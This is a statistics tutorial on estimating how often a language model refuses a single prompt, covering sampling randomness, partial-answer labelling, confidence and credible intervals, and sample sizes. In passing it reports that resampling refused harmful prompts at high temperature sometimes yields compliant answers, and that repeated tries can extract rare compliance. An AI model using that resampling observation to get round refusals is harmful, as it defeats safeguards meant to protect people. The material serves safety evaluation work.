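# Estimating a language model's refusal rate on one prompt: sample sizes and confidence intervals

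## What a refusal rate on one prompt is

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, and most models choose each piece partly at random. Developers usually train these models to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Because of the randomness, a model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it fully on the next. The refusal rate on a prompt is the probability that the model refuses it, which a tester can estimate by sending the prompt many times and counting the refusals.

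Suppose a tester sends one prompt 20 times, each time in a new conversation, and counts 3 refusals. The observed rate is 15%, but another batch of 20 might easily contain 1 refusal or 5. To draw conclusions about the model's behaviour on that request, the tester needs both statistics and a precise account of what was being counted.

### Why responses vary

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, breaks text generation into steps. The model takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary. A formula converts the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

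A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, a token with score sᵢ has probability

exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Take a toy case with only two possible openings, one that leads to an answer and one, scoring a single point lower, that leads to a refusal. The refusal has a 27% chance at temperature 1, 12% at temperature 0.5 and 38% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding, and the refusal never appears.

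The first few tokens matter a good deal in real models too, and sampling different ones can lead to a different kind of response. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found that 87 of 91 greedy refusals of harmful prompts by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, began with the same four words. They also drew ten samples at temperature 2.0, which is very high, for each prompt that a model had refused under greedy decoding. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts produced at least one coherent response that was not a refusal.

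Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all variation. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts five times each at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. The likely cause is small rounding differences when a graphics chip processes many requests at once. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that such differences in token probabilities are negligible when a probability is close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of token is closer.

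Testers can also fix the seed, the starting value of the random number generator. If nothing else changes, a fixed seed reproduces the same response. This helps with debugging, but 20 runs with the same seed provide no more information about the refusal rate than one run.

### What the rate describes

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, define the quantity of interest as the probability that a newly generated output has a given property, such as being a refusal, according to a judge. The judge, which labels the responses, can be a person, a list of phrases or another model. This probability, written p here, is the estimand, the quantity the tester sets out to estimate.

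The refusal rate p is a property of the whole setup, not just the model: the model version, the system prompt (instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's message), the exact wording of the prompt, the temperature, the limit on output length and the judge. If any of these changes, samples from before and after the change estimate different quantities.

Changing the model version or the system prompt can shift the refusal rate a lot. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent biology prompts to 19 models under one fixed system prompt. On the harmless prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6% of the time. A smaller follow-up varied the system prompt. Amazon Nova Pro refused nothing without a system prompt, and refused 86.7% of the time under one that told it to refuse when in doubt. The refusal rates of the two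 Claude models in the follow-up changed by less than 7 percentage points across the same system prompts, so the size of the effect depends on the model. The direction of the effect looks more consistent, since all 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) had a stronger bias toward refusing under system prompts that stressed refusing than under ones that stressed answering. These figures are averages over many prompts, and the rate on any one prompt may change by more or less.

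The wording of the request also affects the refusal rate. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models tended to refuse a harmless task, judging whether a text was offensive, more often when the prompt did not insist on an answer.

Some parts of the setup are easy to overlook. A short output limit can hide a refusal, because some responses start as if complying and decline later. Howard and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens, and Larsen limited them to 512. Company filters may also block a request before the model responds. Weidener and colleagues count these blocks as refusals, so their rates measure the service customers use, not the model alone. Testers also can't always choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the setting. The tester then estimates p under whatever sampling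 the provider uses, and should say so.

The measured refusal rate also depends on the judge that labels the responses. Larsen had two models label the same 35,005 responses. Llama 3.1 70B classified 87.0% of them as refusals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku classified 80.4%. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a list of stock phrases caught 36% of the refusals that human readers had marked, while a model built for safety checks caught 84%. As Kher and colleagues point out, if the judge is random, p describes the whole pipeline rather than the model under test alone.

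### Partial answers

Calculating a refusal rate requires a rule for which responses count as refusals. Many responses, such as a warning followed by half the information, a safer alternative, or a question back to the user, are neither clear refusals nor clear answers. For one request for harmful instructions, Larsen reports 3 refusals in 20 responses, along with 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. The refusal rate depends on how one counts the 9 partial answers.

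| Treatment of the 9 partial answers | Refusals | Responses counted | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as compliance | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| Leave them out | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Count them as refusals | 12 | 20 | 60% |

More sampling would not close that gap. Researchers also have not agreed on how to classify partial or ambiguous responses. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) counts partial compliance as compliance and has a separate class for unclear responses, while *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) groups partial answers with refusals. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. It keeps ambiguous responses in the total but does not count them as refusals, so each one lowers the refusal rate as much as a full answer would.

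The measured refusal rate depends on which responses count as refusals. Judges in Weidener and colleagues' study sorted responses into five classes: compliance, partial compliance, direct refusal, indirect refusal and non-responsive. Direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of responses. The rate rises to 31.5% if non-responsive responses also count, and to 47.3% if partial compliance counts too.

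In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators disagreed over responses that asked for clarification, or that disclaimed an ability and then helped anyway, so better judges would not solve the problem. Gupta and Tanwisuth object that standard evaluations often score a clarifying question as a refusal, although the two are very different behaviours. A tester can keep several categories and estimate a rate for each, since "partial or not" is also a yes-or-no label. For a single refusal rate, it is sensible to fix the labelling rule before looking at the responses and to publish the number of partial answers, so that readers can recompute the rate under another rule.

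### The binomial model

Once every response has a yes-or-no label, each sample is a Bernoulli trial: an event with two possible outcomes, one of which has probability p. If n samples all have the same p and are independent of one another, the number of refusals X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n samples are refusals. For 3 refusals in 20 samples, it is 1,140. If p is 15%, the formula gives a 24% chance of exactly 3 refusals. That chance is 6% if p is 5%, 7% if p is 30%, and 0.1% if p is 50%. So 3 refusals in 20 is a plausible result for true rates from 5% to 30%, but very unlikely for a true rate of 50%.

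Both assumptions can fail. Larsen's 20 responses per prompt include five at each of four temperatures. Because p may differ between temperatures, the share of refusals among the 20 estimates an average over the four settings. The responses are not independent if, say, a service returns a stored response instead of generating a new one.

The natural estimate of p is the observed rate, x/n. Its typical error follows from the model. A single Bernoulli trial has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent trials divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error:

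SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Because p is unknown, testers usually substitute the observed rate. For 3 refusals in 20 samples, this gives a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 20) = 0.080, or 8 percentage points, which is more than half the estimate. The substitution fails at the extremes. With 0 refusals in 20, it gives a standard error of zero, even though 20 samples can't prove that the model never refuses.

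These formulas work equally well for counting compliances instead of refusals. If a model refuses 3 times in 20, it complies 17 times in 20, a rate of 85% with the same standard error. Estimating a rare compliance rate is therefore the same statistical problem as estimating a rare refusal rate. Safety testers often care more about rare compliances. If a model complies with a dangerous request 2% of the time, someone who tries ten times has an 18% chance of getting at least one answer.

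### Confidence, credibility and coverage

A standard error is usually a step towards a confidence interval. For 3 refusals in 20 samples, one common method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% confidence interval from 5.2% to 36.0%. The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval that contains p. If many testers each drew 20 fresh samples and used a method that works as intended, about 95% of their intervals would contain p. This doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of lying between 5.2% and 36.0%, because p is fixed in this framework and any one interval either contains it or does not.

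A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true value. It can differ from the stated 95%, partly because 20 samples allow only 21 possible counts and therefore at most 21 intervals. Coverage also varies with p, so a method's coverage may be close to 95% for middling rates but far from it when refusals are rare.

A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing p, given the model and a prior. The prior is a distribution that the tester chooses to express which values of p seemed plausible before seeing the data. Kher and colleagues use a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. With a Beta(α, β) prior, x refusals in n samples lead to a Beta(α + x, β + n − x) distribution for p. Under a flat prior, α = β = 1, the 3-in-20 result gives Beta(4, 18), and the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 5.4% to 36.3%. This range almost matches the Wilson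 interval, and such similarity is one reason people confuse credible intervals with confidence intervals. The two can differ more with fewer samples or a strongly informative prior.

### Three questions

Testers may want to learn three different things from a count like 3 in 20. The first is p, the refusal rate on this exact wording. Everything above applies directly to p, so the best estimate is 15%, with a wide interval around it.

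Another question is how often the model refuses this kind of request. The answer is an average over many wordings, so estimating it requires sampling different wordings rather than repeating one. Suppose half of the natural phrasings of a request have a refusal rate of 5% and the other half 95%. A tester who picked a phrasing from the 5% group could draw thousands of samples and get a very narrow interval around 5%, far from the average of 50%.

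Testers may also want to know only whether the model refuses the prompt more often than not, which takes much less data when p is far from one half. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single response agreed with the majority label of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time. But as Kher and colleagues observe, one response cannot distinguish a rate of 0.6 from a rate of 0.99. With 3 refusals in 20, the majority question is almost settled, since a setup that refused half the time would produce 3 or fewer only about once in 800 such experiments. If Larsen's 9 partial answers count as refusals, the same responses give 12 in 20. That leaves the question open, because a setup that refused exactly half the time would produce 12 or more in a quarter of experiments.

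## Interval formulas for a count of refusals

Several methods can be used to calculate a 95% interval from 3 refusals in 20 samples. Their intervals are mostly similar for that count, but differ more when the model never refuses. All the methods assume that the number of refusals follows a binomial distribution. In the formulas, p̂ is the observed rate, x/n, and z is 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

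### The Wald interval

The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws has a roughly normal distribution. It is named after a related test, but the formula is much older. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, trace it to Laplace in 1812. For 3 refusals in 20, the interval runs from −0.6% to 30.6%.

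A refusal rate can't be negative, but the lower end of the Wald interval falls below 0 whenever x is 1, 2 or 3 and n is at least 14, however large the sample. Cutting the interval off at 0 doesn't solve the problem, because the interval still includes p = 0, and a model that never refuses can't produce any refusals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show the same failures on real model evaluations, including a 20-question tool-use test where some Wald intervals extended past the possible range and others shrank to a single point.

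The formula is weak because it calculates the standard error only once, at the observed rate. With 20 samples, the standard error is 4.9 points if the true refusal rate p is 5%, 8.0 points if p is 15%, and 10.7 points if p is 35%. If the observed rate is 15%, the formula uses 8.0 points in both directions, which puts both ends of the interval too low.

### Wilson's interval and the score test

Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, introduced an interval that recalculates the standard error for each candidate value of p. Its modern derivation starts from a score test. To test whether p could equal some value p₀, the tester measures how far p̂ lies from p₀, in standard errors calculated at p₀:

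(p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

The test rejects p₀ if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 3 refusals in 20, a p₀ of 5% gives 2.05, so the test rejects it. A p₀ of 10% gives 0.75, so the test does not reject it. The Wilson interval contains every p₀ that the test does not reject. Statisticians call this construction inverting the test.

To find the ends of the interval, the tester sets the expression equal to ±z, squares both sides and collects the terms in p:

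(n + z²)p² − (2x + z²)p + x²/n = 0

The two solutions of this quadratic equation are the two ends:

[ x + z²/2 ± z · √( x(n − x)/n + z²/4 ) ] / (n + z²)

For 3 refusals in 20, the interval is (4.92 ± 3.67) / 23.84, or 5.2% to 36.0%. The upper end is 21 points from the observed rate of 15% and the lower end only 10, because the standard error grows as p moves from 0 towards 50%.

The centre of the interval is 20.6%, which is higher than the observed rate of 15%. Agresti and Coull explain the centre as a weighted average of the observed rate and 50%, with weights n/(n + z²) and z²/(n + z²). At n = 20, the observed rate has 84% of the weight. For a 95% interval, z² is close to 4, so the centre is nearly (x + 2)/(n + 4). This led them to a shortcut, which is to add two refusals and two compliances to the data and then apply the Wald formula. The 3-in-20 result becomes 5 in 24, and the interval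 runs from 4.6% to 37.1%.

The shortcut is meant for intervals, and its centre is a poor estimate of a rare refusal rate. After 0 refusals in 20, the centre is 2/24, or 8.3%. By Agresti and Coull's formula, the centre has a smaller average squared error than the observed rate at n = 20 only if p is between about 20% and 80%. A tester can therefore report the observed rate with a Wilson interval, even though the rate isn't at the interval's centre.

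### Exact limits from binomial probabilities

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, published charts for reading off confidence limits for a proportion. Their method needs no normal approximation, because it inverts tests that use the binomial probabilities themselves. For 3 refusals in 20, the limits solve two equations:

- lower limit: P(X ≥ 3) = 0.025, which gives p = 3.2%
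- upper limit: P(X ≤ 3) = 0.025, which gives p = 37.9%

If p were below 3.2%, a count of 3 or more would occur less than 2.5% of the time, as would a count of 3 or fewer if p were above 37.9%.

The main argument for this interval is that its coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the value of p. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. It adds that the binomial distribution often describes the data accurately, whereas most statistical models only approximate them.

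The guarantee makes the exact interval wider, at almost 35 points here against 31 for Wilson's. Because refusals come in whole numbers, the method usually can't leave exactly 2.5% in each tail, so it leaves less. Agresti and Coull prefer a shorter interval whose coverage is usually close to 95%, even if it sometimes drops below. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" unless a user strictly needs the guarantee. The guarantee fails if the samples are dependent or p changes during the run.

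### Credible intervals from a beta distribution

The update of a beta prior described earlier follows from Bayes' rule. The density of a Beta(a, b) prior is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

and the probability of x refusals in n samples is proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which simply adds the exponents:

pᵃ⁺ˣ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ˣ⁻¹

This is the density of a Beta(a + x, b + n − x) distribution, called the posterior. Its mean is (a + x)/(a + b + n), so the prior has the same effect as adding a imaginary refusals and b imaginary compliances to the data.

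Two priors are common when a tester wants to assume little. For 3 refusals in 20, the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which is the flat prior used earlier, gives a posterior of Beta(4, 18), with a mean of 18.2% and a 95% interval of 5.4% to 36.3%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. Its posterior is Beta(3.5, 17.5), with a mean of 16.7%, and a table by Brown and colleagues lists the 95% interval as 4.4% to 34.9%. Both intervals are equal-tailed, with 2.5% of the posterior probability on each side.

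The lower limit of the exact interval is the 2.5% point of a Beta(3, 18) distribution, and its upper limit is the 97.5% point of a Beta(4, 17). The parameters of the Jeffreys posterior, Beta(3.5, 17.5), are halfway between those of these two distributions, so the Jeffreys interval lies inside the exact one whenever there is at least one refusal and one compliance.

| Method | Lower end, 3 in 20 | Upper end, 3 in 20 |
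|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.6% | 30.6% |
| Wilson | 5.2% | 36.0% |
| Add two refusals and two compliances | 4.6% | 37.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.2% | 37.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 5.4% | 36.3% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 4.4% | 34.9% |

Apart from the Wald interval, the methods give endpoints that differ by about 3 points or less, which is small next to a width of more than 30 points. The free Python library SciPy has functions for the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals and for the beta distribution, and Bowyer and colleagues give code that computes all three kinds in a few lines. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

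### When the model never refuses

If the model complies all 20 times, the estimated standard error is zero, and the Wald interval shrinks to a single point at 0%.

Wilson's equation has a simple solution in this case. With x = 0, it reduces to (n + z²)p² = z²p, so the ends are 0 and

z² / (n + z²)

The upper end is 16.1% for 20 samples and 3.7% for 100.

An exact upper bound follows from a short argument. If the refusal rate is p, the chance of n compliances in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

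(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 samples this is 13.9%. At any higher refusal rate, a run of 20 compliances would happen less than 5% of the time.

The same equation leads to a rule of thumb. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. This is the rule of three, which medical researchers know mainly from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In one of its examples, none of the first 167 patients given a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging had a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) return to this example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*.

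*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, the rule slightly overstates the bound, giving 15% for 20 samples when the exact bound is 13.9%. At 100 samples, both round to 3.0%.

The same bounds apply to compliances. If a model refuses a dangerous request 100 times out of 100, the upper bound on its compliance rate is 3.0%.

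### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The rule of three gives a one-sided bound, with a 5% chance that the bound falls below the true rate. A two-sided 95% interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, so its upper end is higher. For zero refusals, the upper end of the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. With 20 samples, this is 16.8%, compared with 13.9% for the exact one-sided bound.

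The bound 3/n is a one-sided 95% limit, which is easy to confuse with the upper limit of the usual two-sided interval. Eypasch and colleagues describe it as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval and as the "maximum risk", although no finite sample can establish a maximum.

| Method | 0 in 20, two-sided | 0 in 20, one-sided | 0 in 100, two-sided | 0 in 100, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
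| Wald | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wilson | 16.1% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 16.8% | 13.9% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 16.1% | 13.3% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 11.7% | 9.0% | 2.5% | 1.9% |

(The table gives upper ends. The one-sided figures use z = 1.645 for Wilson's method and the 95% point of the posterior for the Bayesian ones.)

Wilson's one-sided 95% upper bound is too low when a tester sees no refusals. For 20 samples the bound is 11.9%, but if that were the true refusal rate, a tester would still see no refusals 7.9% of the time, more than the intended 5%. The exact bound is just as easy to calculate, so there is little reason to use Wilson's for a one-sided claim in this case.

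A tester should choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before collecting the data, even though switching to the one-sided bound can be tempting after a count of zero. The lower end of the two-sided interval is then 0, which can't be too high, so the interval can only be wrong at its upper end. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that a nominal 95% interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence. Replacing it with the one-sided 95% bound seems to restore the intended level.

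StatPages added an adjustment of this kind to its online calculator, *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, in 2004 and removed it in 2007 because the resulting intervals could cover the true value less than 95% of the time. For example, suppose the true refusal rate is 14%, and a tester takes 20 samples, using the one-sided bound if the count is zero and the two-sided exact interval otherwise. A count of zero has a probability of 4.9% and gives an upper bound of 13.9%, just below the true rate. A count of 7 or more has a probability of 1.5% and gives an interval entirely above the true rate. The tester therefore misses the true rate 6.4% of the time, so coverage is 93.6%. Always using the two-sided interval would give 98.5% coverage at the same refusal rate.

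### Choosing a prior when the count is zero

The uniform and Jeffreys priors lead to similar conclusions for 3 refusals in 20, but not for 0 in 20. With 0 in 20, the posterior mean is 1/22, or 4.5%, under the uniform prior and 0.5/21, or 2.4%, under the Jeffreys prior. More samples without a refusal shrink both means, but the first stays about twice the second. After 0 in 100, they are 1.0% and 0.5%. The ratio persists because the posterior mean under a Beta(a, b) prior is a/(a + b + n) when there are no refusals, so its numerator comes entirely from the prior.

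Winkler and colleagues conclude that the supposedly neutral priors Beta(a, a), with a between 0 and 1, are not really noninformative when the count is zero. After 0 events in 20 trials, the posterior's 95th percentile ranges from almost 0 to 13.3%, depending on a. With 10 trials, it can be as high as 23.8%. Under Beta(0, 0), the posterior concentrates at zero, which is the same problem the Wald interval has.

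The uniform prior is simple, and of the priors in that family it gives the highest upper bound after a count of zero. Under this prior, the posterior mean probability of an event that has occurred m times in a row is (m + 1)/(m + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. After 20 compliances in a row, the rule puts the probability of another at 21/22. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the rule's history and notes that Venn, Keynes and many others ridiculed it. One objection in the case of refusals is that the uniform prior gives only a 5% chance to refusal rates below 5%, which seems far too low for an ordinary harmless prompt. The prior is also uniform only on one scale, and a tester who spread belief evenly over the logarithm of the odds of refusal would get a different prior.

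The Jeffreys prior avoids the problem of scale because its rule gives equivalent priors for p, the odds or any other smooth rescaling. It puts about 14% of its probability below a refusal rate of 5% and another 14% above 95%, which better matches models that nearly always comply with some requests and nearly always refuse others. Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys interval, alongside Wilson's, for samples of 40 or fewer, partly because its coverage is good on average. But they found that its upper limit is too low when there are no refusals, and they offer a modified version that uses the Clopper–Pearson limit instead. For 0 refusals in 20, this raises the upper limit from 11.7% to 16.8%. A tester who sees no refusals should therefore not rely on the unmodified limit.

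Winkler and colleagues prefer an informative prior, which reflects what the analyst knows. Any symmetric prior gives a 50% chance that p is above one half, which nobody believes in many problems. They suggest choosing a prior mean and one or two percentiles, then fitting a beta distribution to them. For the contrast agent, they set the mean at the old agent's risk of 0.15% and judged that the risk had a 95% chance of being below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both judgements. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95th percentile is 0.11%, far below the 1.8% upper bound from the rule of three.

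That precision comes mostly from assuming that the new agent resembles the old one. For language models, the equivalent assumption would be that a new version refuses a prompt about as often as the previous version did. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) tested this on simulated models by adding results from an older version of each model to the data on its update, then ranking the updated models. The old results improved the ranking when there were few new trials. With 16 old trials per question, though, they made the ranking worse as new trials accumulated. The simulated updates were small, and real ones can be much larger, like the jump in refusals that Weidener and colleagues found between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A prior from an old version should therefore count as only a few samples, unless the tester has evidence that the behaviour carried over.

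### Reporting how much the prior matters

The simplest way to report sensitivity to the prior is to publish the refusal count x and the sample size n, name the prior, and repeat the calculation under at least one other prior. An informative prior might come from a tester who expects a refusal rate of about 5% on a prompt and sees a 95% chance that it is below 15%. A Beta(1, 19) prior fits these judgements closely and is equivalent to 20 earlier samples with 1 refusal.

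| | Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | Informative, Beta(1, 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean after 0 in 20 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| One-sided 95% bound after 0 in 20 | 13.3% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| Probability that p is below 10%, after 0 in 20 | 89% | 96% | 98% |
| Mean after 3 in 20 | 18.2% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| 95% interval after 3 in 20 | 5.4% to 36.3% | 4.4% to 34.9% | 2.9% to 20.9% |

Suppose the tester wants to be 95% sure that the refusal rate is below 10%. After 0 refusals in 20 samples, the probability that it is below 10% exceeds 95% under the Jeffreys and informative priors but not under the uniform prior. The conclusion therefore depends on the prior, and an honest report would include that. Eight more samples without a refusal would raise the probability above 95% under the uniform prior too.

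The informative prior has its largest effect after 3 refusals, where it lowers the mean from about 17% to 10%. If the prompt really is unusual, this makes the estimate worse. Researchers should choose such a prior before seeing the responses, and Hariri and colleagues warn that people could pick priors afterward to exaggerate a model's performance.

The choice of summary also matters. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders that had given about 13,000 correct negative results before its first positive, for the newborn daughter of co-author Smith. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gave a probability of about 2% that she had the disorder, while using the posterior mean under an informative prior gave 5.3%. The upper bound made the disorder seem less likely than the evidence suggested, even though it looked cautious. Similarly,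 if a model answers a dangerous request 20 times out of 20, quoting the upper bound of 13.9% as its refusal rate makes the model look safer than the data suggest.

Predictions should use the whole posterior rather than just its mean. Suppose a tester has seen 0 refusals in 20 samples and plans to draw 20 more. Under the uniform prior, the probability of at least one refusal in the new samples is 20/41, or 49%. Treating the posterior mean of 4.5% as the known refusal rate gives 61%, which is too high because it ignores the possibility that p is much closer to 0. Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability calculated from the whole posterior is 29%.

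### Three labels instead of two

A tester who keeps partial answers as a separate category has three probabilities to estimate: refusal, partial answer and full answer. They must add up to 1, so separate beta priors for each would not fit together. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to three or more categories. The update works in the same way, by adding the observed counts to the parameters of the prior:

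Dirichlet(a₁, a₂, a₃) becomes Dirichlet(a₁ + x₁, a₂ + x₂, a₃ + x₃)

Hariri and colleagues propose this method for language model evaluations in general. Their experiments rank models on competition mathematics, but they list refusal among the categories an evaluator might record. By default they use a uniform prior, which adds 1 to the count in each category.

Larsen's example from earlier, with 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers, gives a Dirichlet(4, 10, 9) posterior if one treats all 20 responses as coming from the same setup. The posterior means are 17.4% for refusal, 43.5% for a partial answer and 39.1% for a full answer. Each probability has a beta distribution. For refusal it is Beta(4, 19), which gives a 95% interval of 5.2% to 34.9%. Adding the parameters of two categories merges them, so the probability of a refusal or a partial answer has a Beta(14, 9) distribution,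 with a mean of 60.9%.

The refusal estimate falls from 18.2% with two labels to 17.4% with three, although the number of refusals is the same. This happens because the mean refusal rate under a uniform prior is one half with two categories but one third with three. Splitting the non-refusals into more categories would keep lowering the estimate. A tester can prevent this by dividing the prior weight for non-refusals among the new categories. With a Dirichlet(1, ½, ½) prior, the posterior for refusal is Beta(4, 18), the same as with two labels.

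The method also handles weighted scores. Suppose a tester scores a refusal as 1, a partial answer as ½ and a full answer as 0. Under the uniform prior, the posterior mean of the score is (4 × 1 + 10 × ½)/23, or 0.39. The formula from Hariri and colleagues gives the standard deviation, which for one prompt is

√( [ Σ mₖwₖ² − (Σ mₖwₖ)² ] / (T + 1) )

where wₖ is the score for category k, mₖ is the posterior mean of its probability, and T is the sum of the posterior's parameters, here 23. The result is 0.073. The score depends on the decision to count a partial answer as half a refusal, so it should appear next to the three separate rates.

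For a single prompt, adding and subtracting 1.96 times this standard deviation is a risky way to form an interval. Hariri and colleagues justify the normal approximation for scores averaged over many questions. With one prompt and 0 refusals in 20, the posterior for the refusal rate under a two-label uniform prior has a mean of 4.5% and a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so the symmetric interval would start at −4%. For a single category, the percentiles of the beta distribution avoid negative values. For a weighted score, the tester can draw many sets of three probabilities from the Dirichlet posterior, calculate the score for each set, and take the middle 95% of the scores.

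## How many samples a useful interval needs

The number of samples a tester needs depends on what the interval is for. Twenty samples can be enough to show that a model refuses a prompt less than half the time, but they are too few to distinguish a refusal rate of 10% from one of 25%. Measuring a rate of 1% with any accuracy takes thousands of samples.

### Precision in percentage points

The simplest plan is to choose a half-width in advance and solve the Wilson formula for n. At an observed rate of 50%, the half-width simplifies to

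z / (2√(n + z²))

The formula gives a half-width of about 33 points for 5 samples, 26 for 10 and 20 for 20. Solving it for the number of samples gives n = z²/(4d²) − z², where d is the half-width. A half-width of 10 points requires 93 samples, 5 points requires 381 and 3 points requires 1,064.

| Samples | Half-width at an observed rate of 50% | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.0 points | – | – |
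| 10 | 26.3 | 19.3 | – |
| 20 | 20.1 | 13.7 | – |
| 100 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,600 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

(A dash marks a rate too low to observe in that many samples. The half-widths extend from the centre of the Wilson interval, not from the observed rate.)

Halving the width takes about four times as many samples, because the standard error has √n in its denominator. The first few samples narrow the interval less than this rule suggests. Going from 5 samples to 20 reduces the half-width from 33 points to 20, rather than to the 16.5 that the rule predicts. This is because the z² in the formula acts like almost four extra samples at both sample sizes.

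For other expected rates, *R/ciss.piegorsch.R*, a file of functions for the statistics language R, gives the general solution. With p as the expected rate and q = p(1 − p),

n = z²/(2d²) · [ q − 2d² + √( q² + 4d²(p − ½)² ) ]

| Expected rate | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93 | 381 | 1,064 | 9,600 |
| 10% | 37 | 141 | 388 | 3,461 |
| 1% | under 100 | under 100 | under 100 | 454 |

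*A comment on sample size calculations for binomial confidence intervals* points out that a plan based on an expected rate does not guarantee the planned width. Suppose a tester expects a rate of 10% and draws 141 samples to get ±5 points. Even if the true rate is 10%, the tester will see 15 or more refusals about 44% of the time, which makes the interval slightly wider than planned. If the observed rate is 20%, the half-width is 6.6 points. The 50% row avoids this problem because the Wilson interval is widest at 50%. With 381 samples, the half-width is at most 5 points, however many of them are refusals.

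### Relative precision for rare refusals

An interval with a half-width of 3 points gives very little information about a refusal rate of 1%. One refusal in 100 samples gives a Wilson interval from 0.2% to 5.4%, and the upper limit is about 30 times the lower limit.

*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) shows that planning for an absolute margin can produce too few samples. For a true rate of 1% and a margin of 4 percentage points, the Wald formula gives a sample size of only 24. About 79% of such experiments would contain no refusals, and the Wald interval would then have zero width. Its coverage under this plan is 21.4%. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals have 97.6% coverage at the same sample size, but they are far too wide to be useful for a 1% rate.

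McGrath and Burke recommend setting the margin as a fraction of the rate itself. The standard error divided by p is

√( (1 − p) / (np) )

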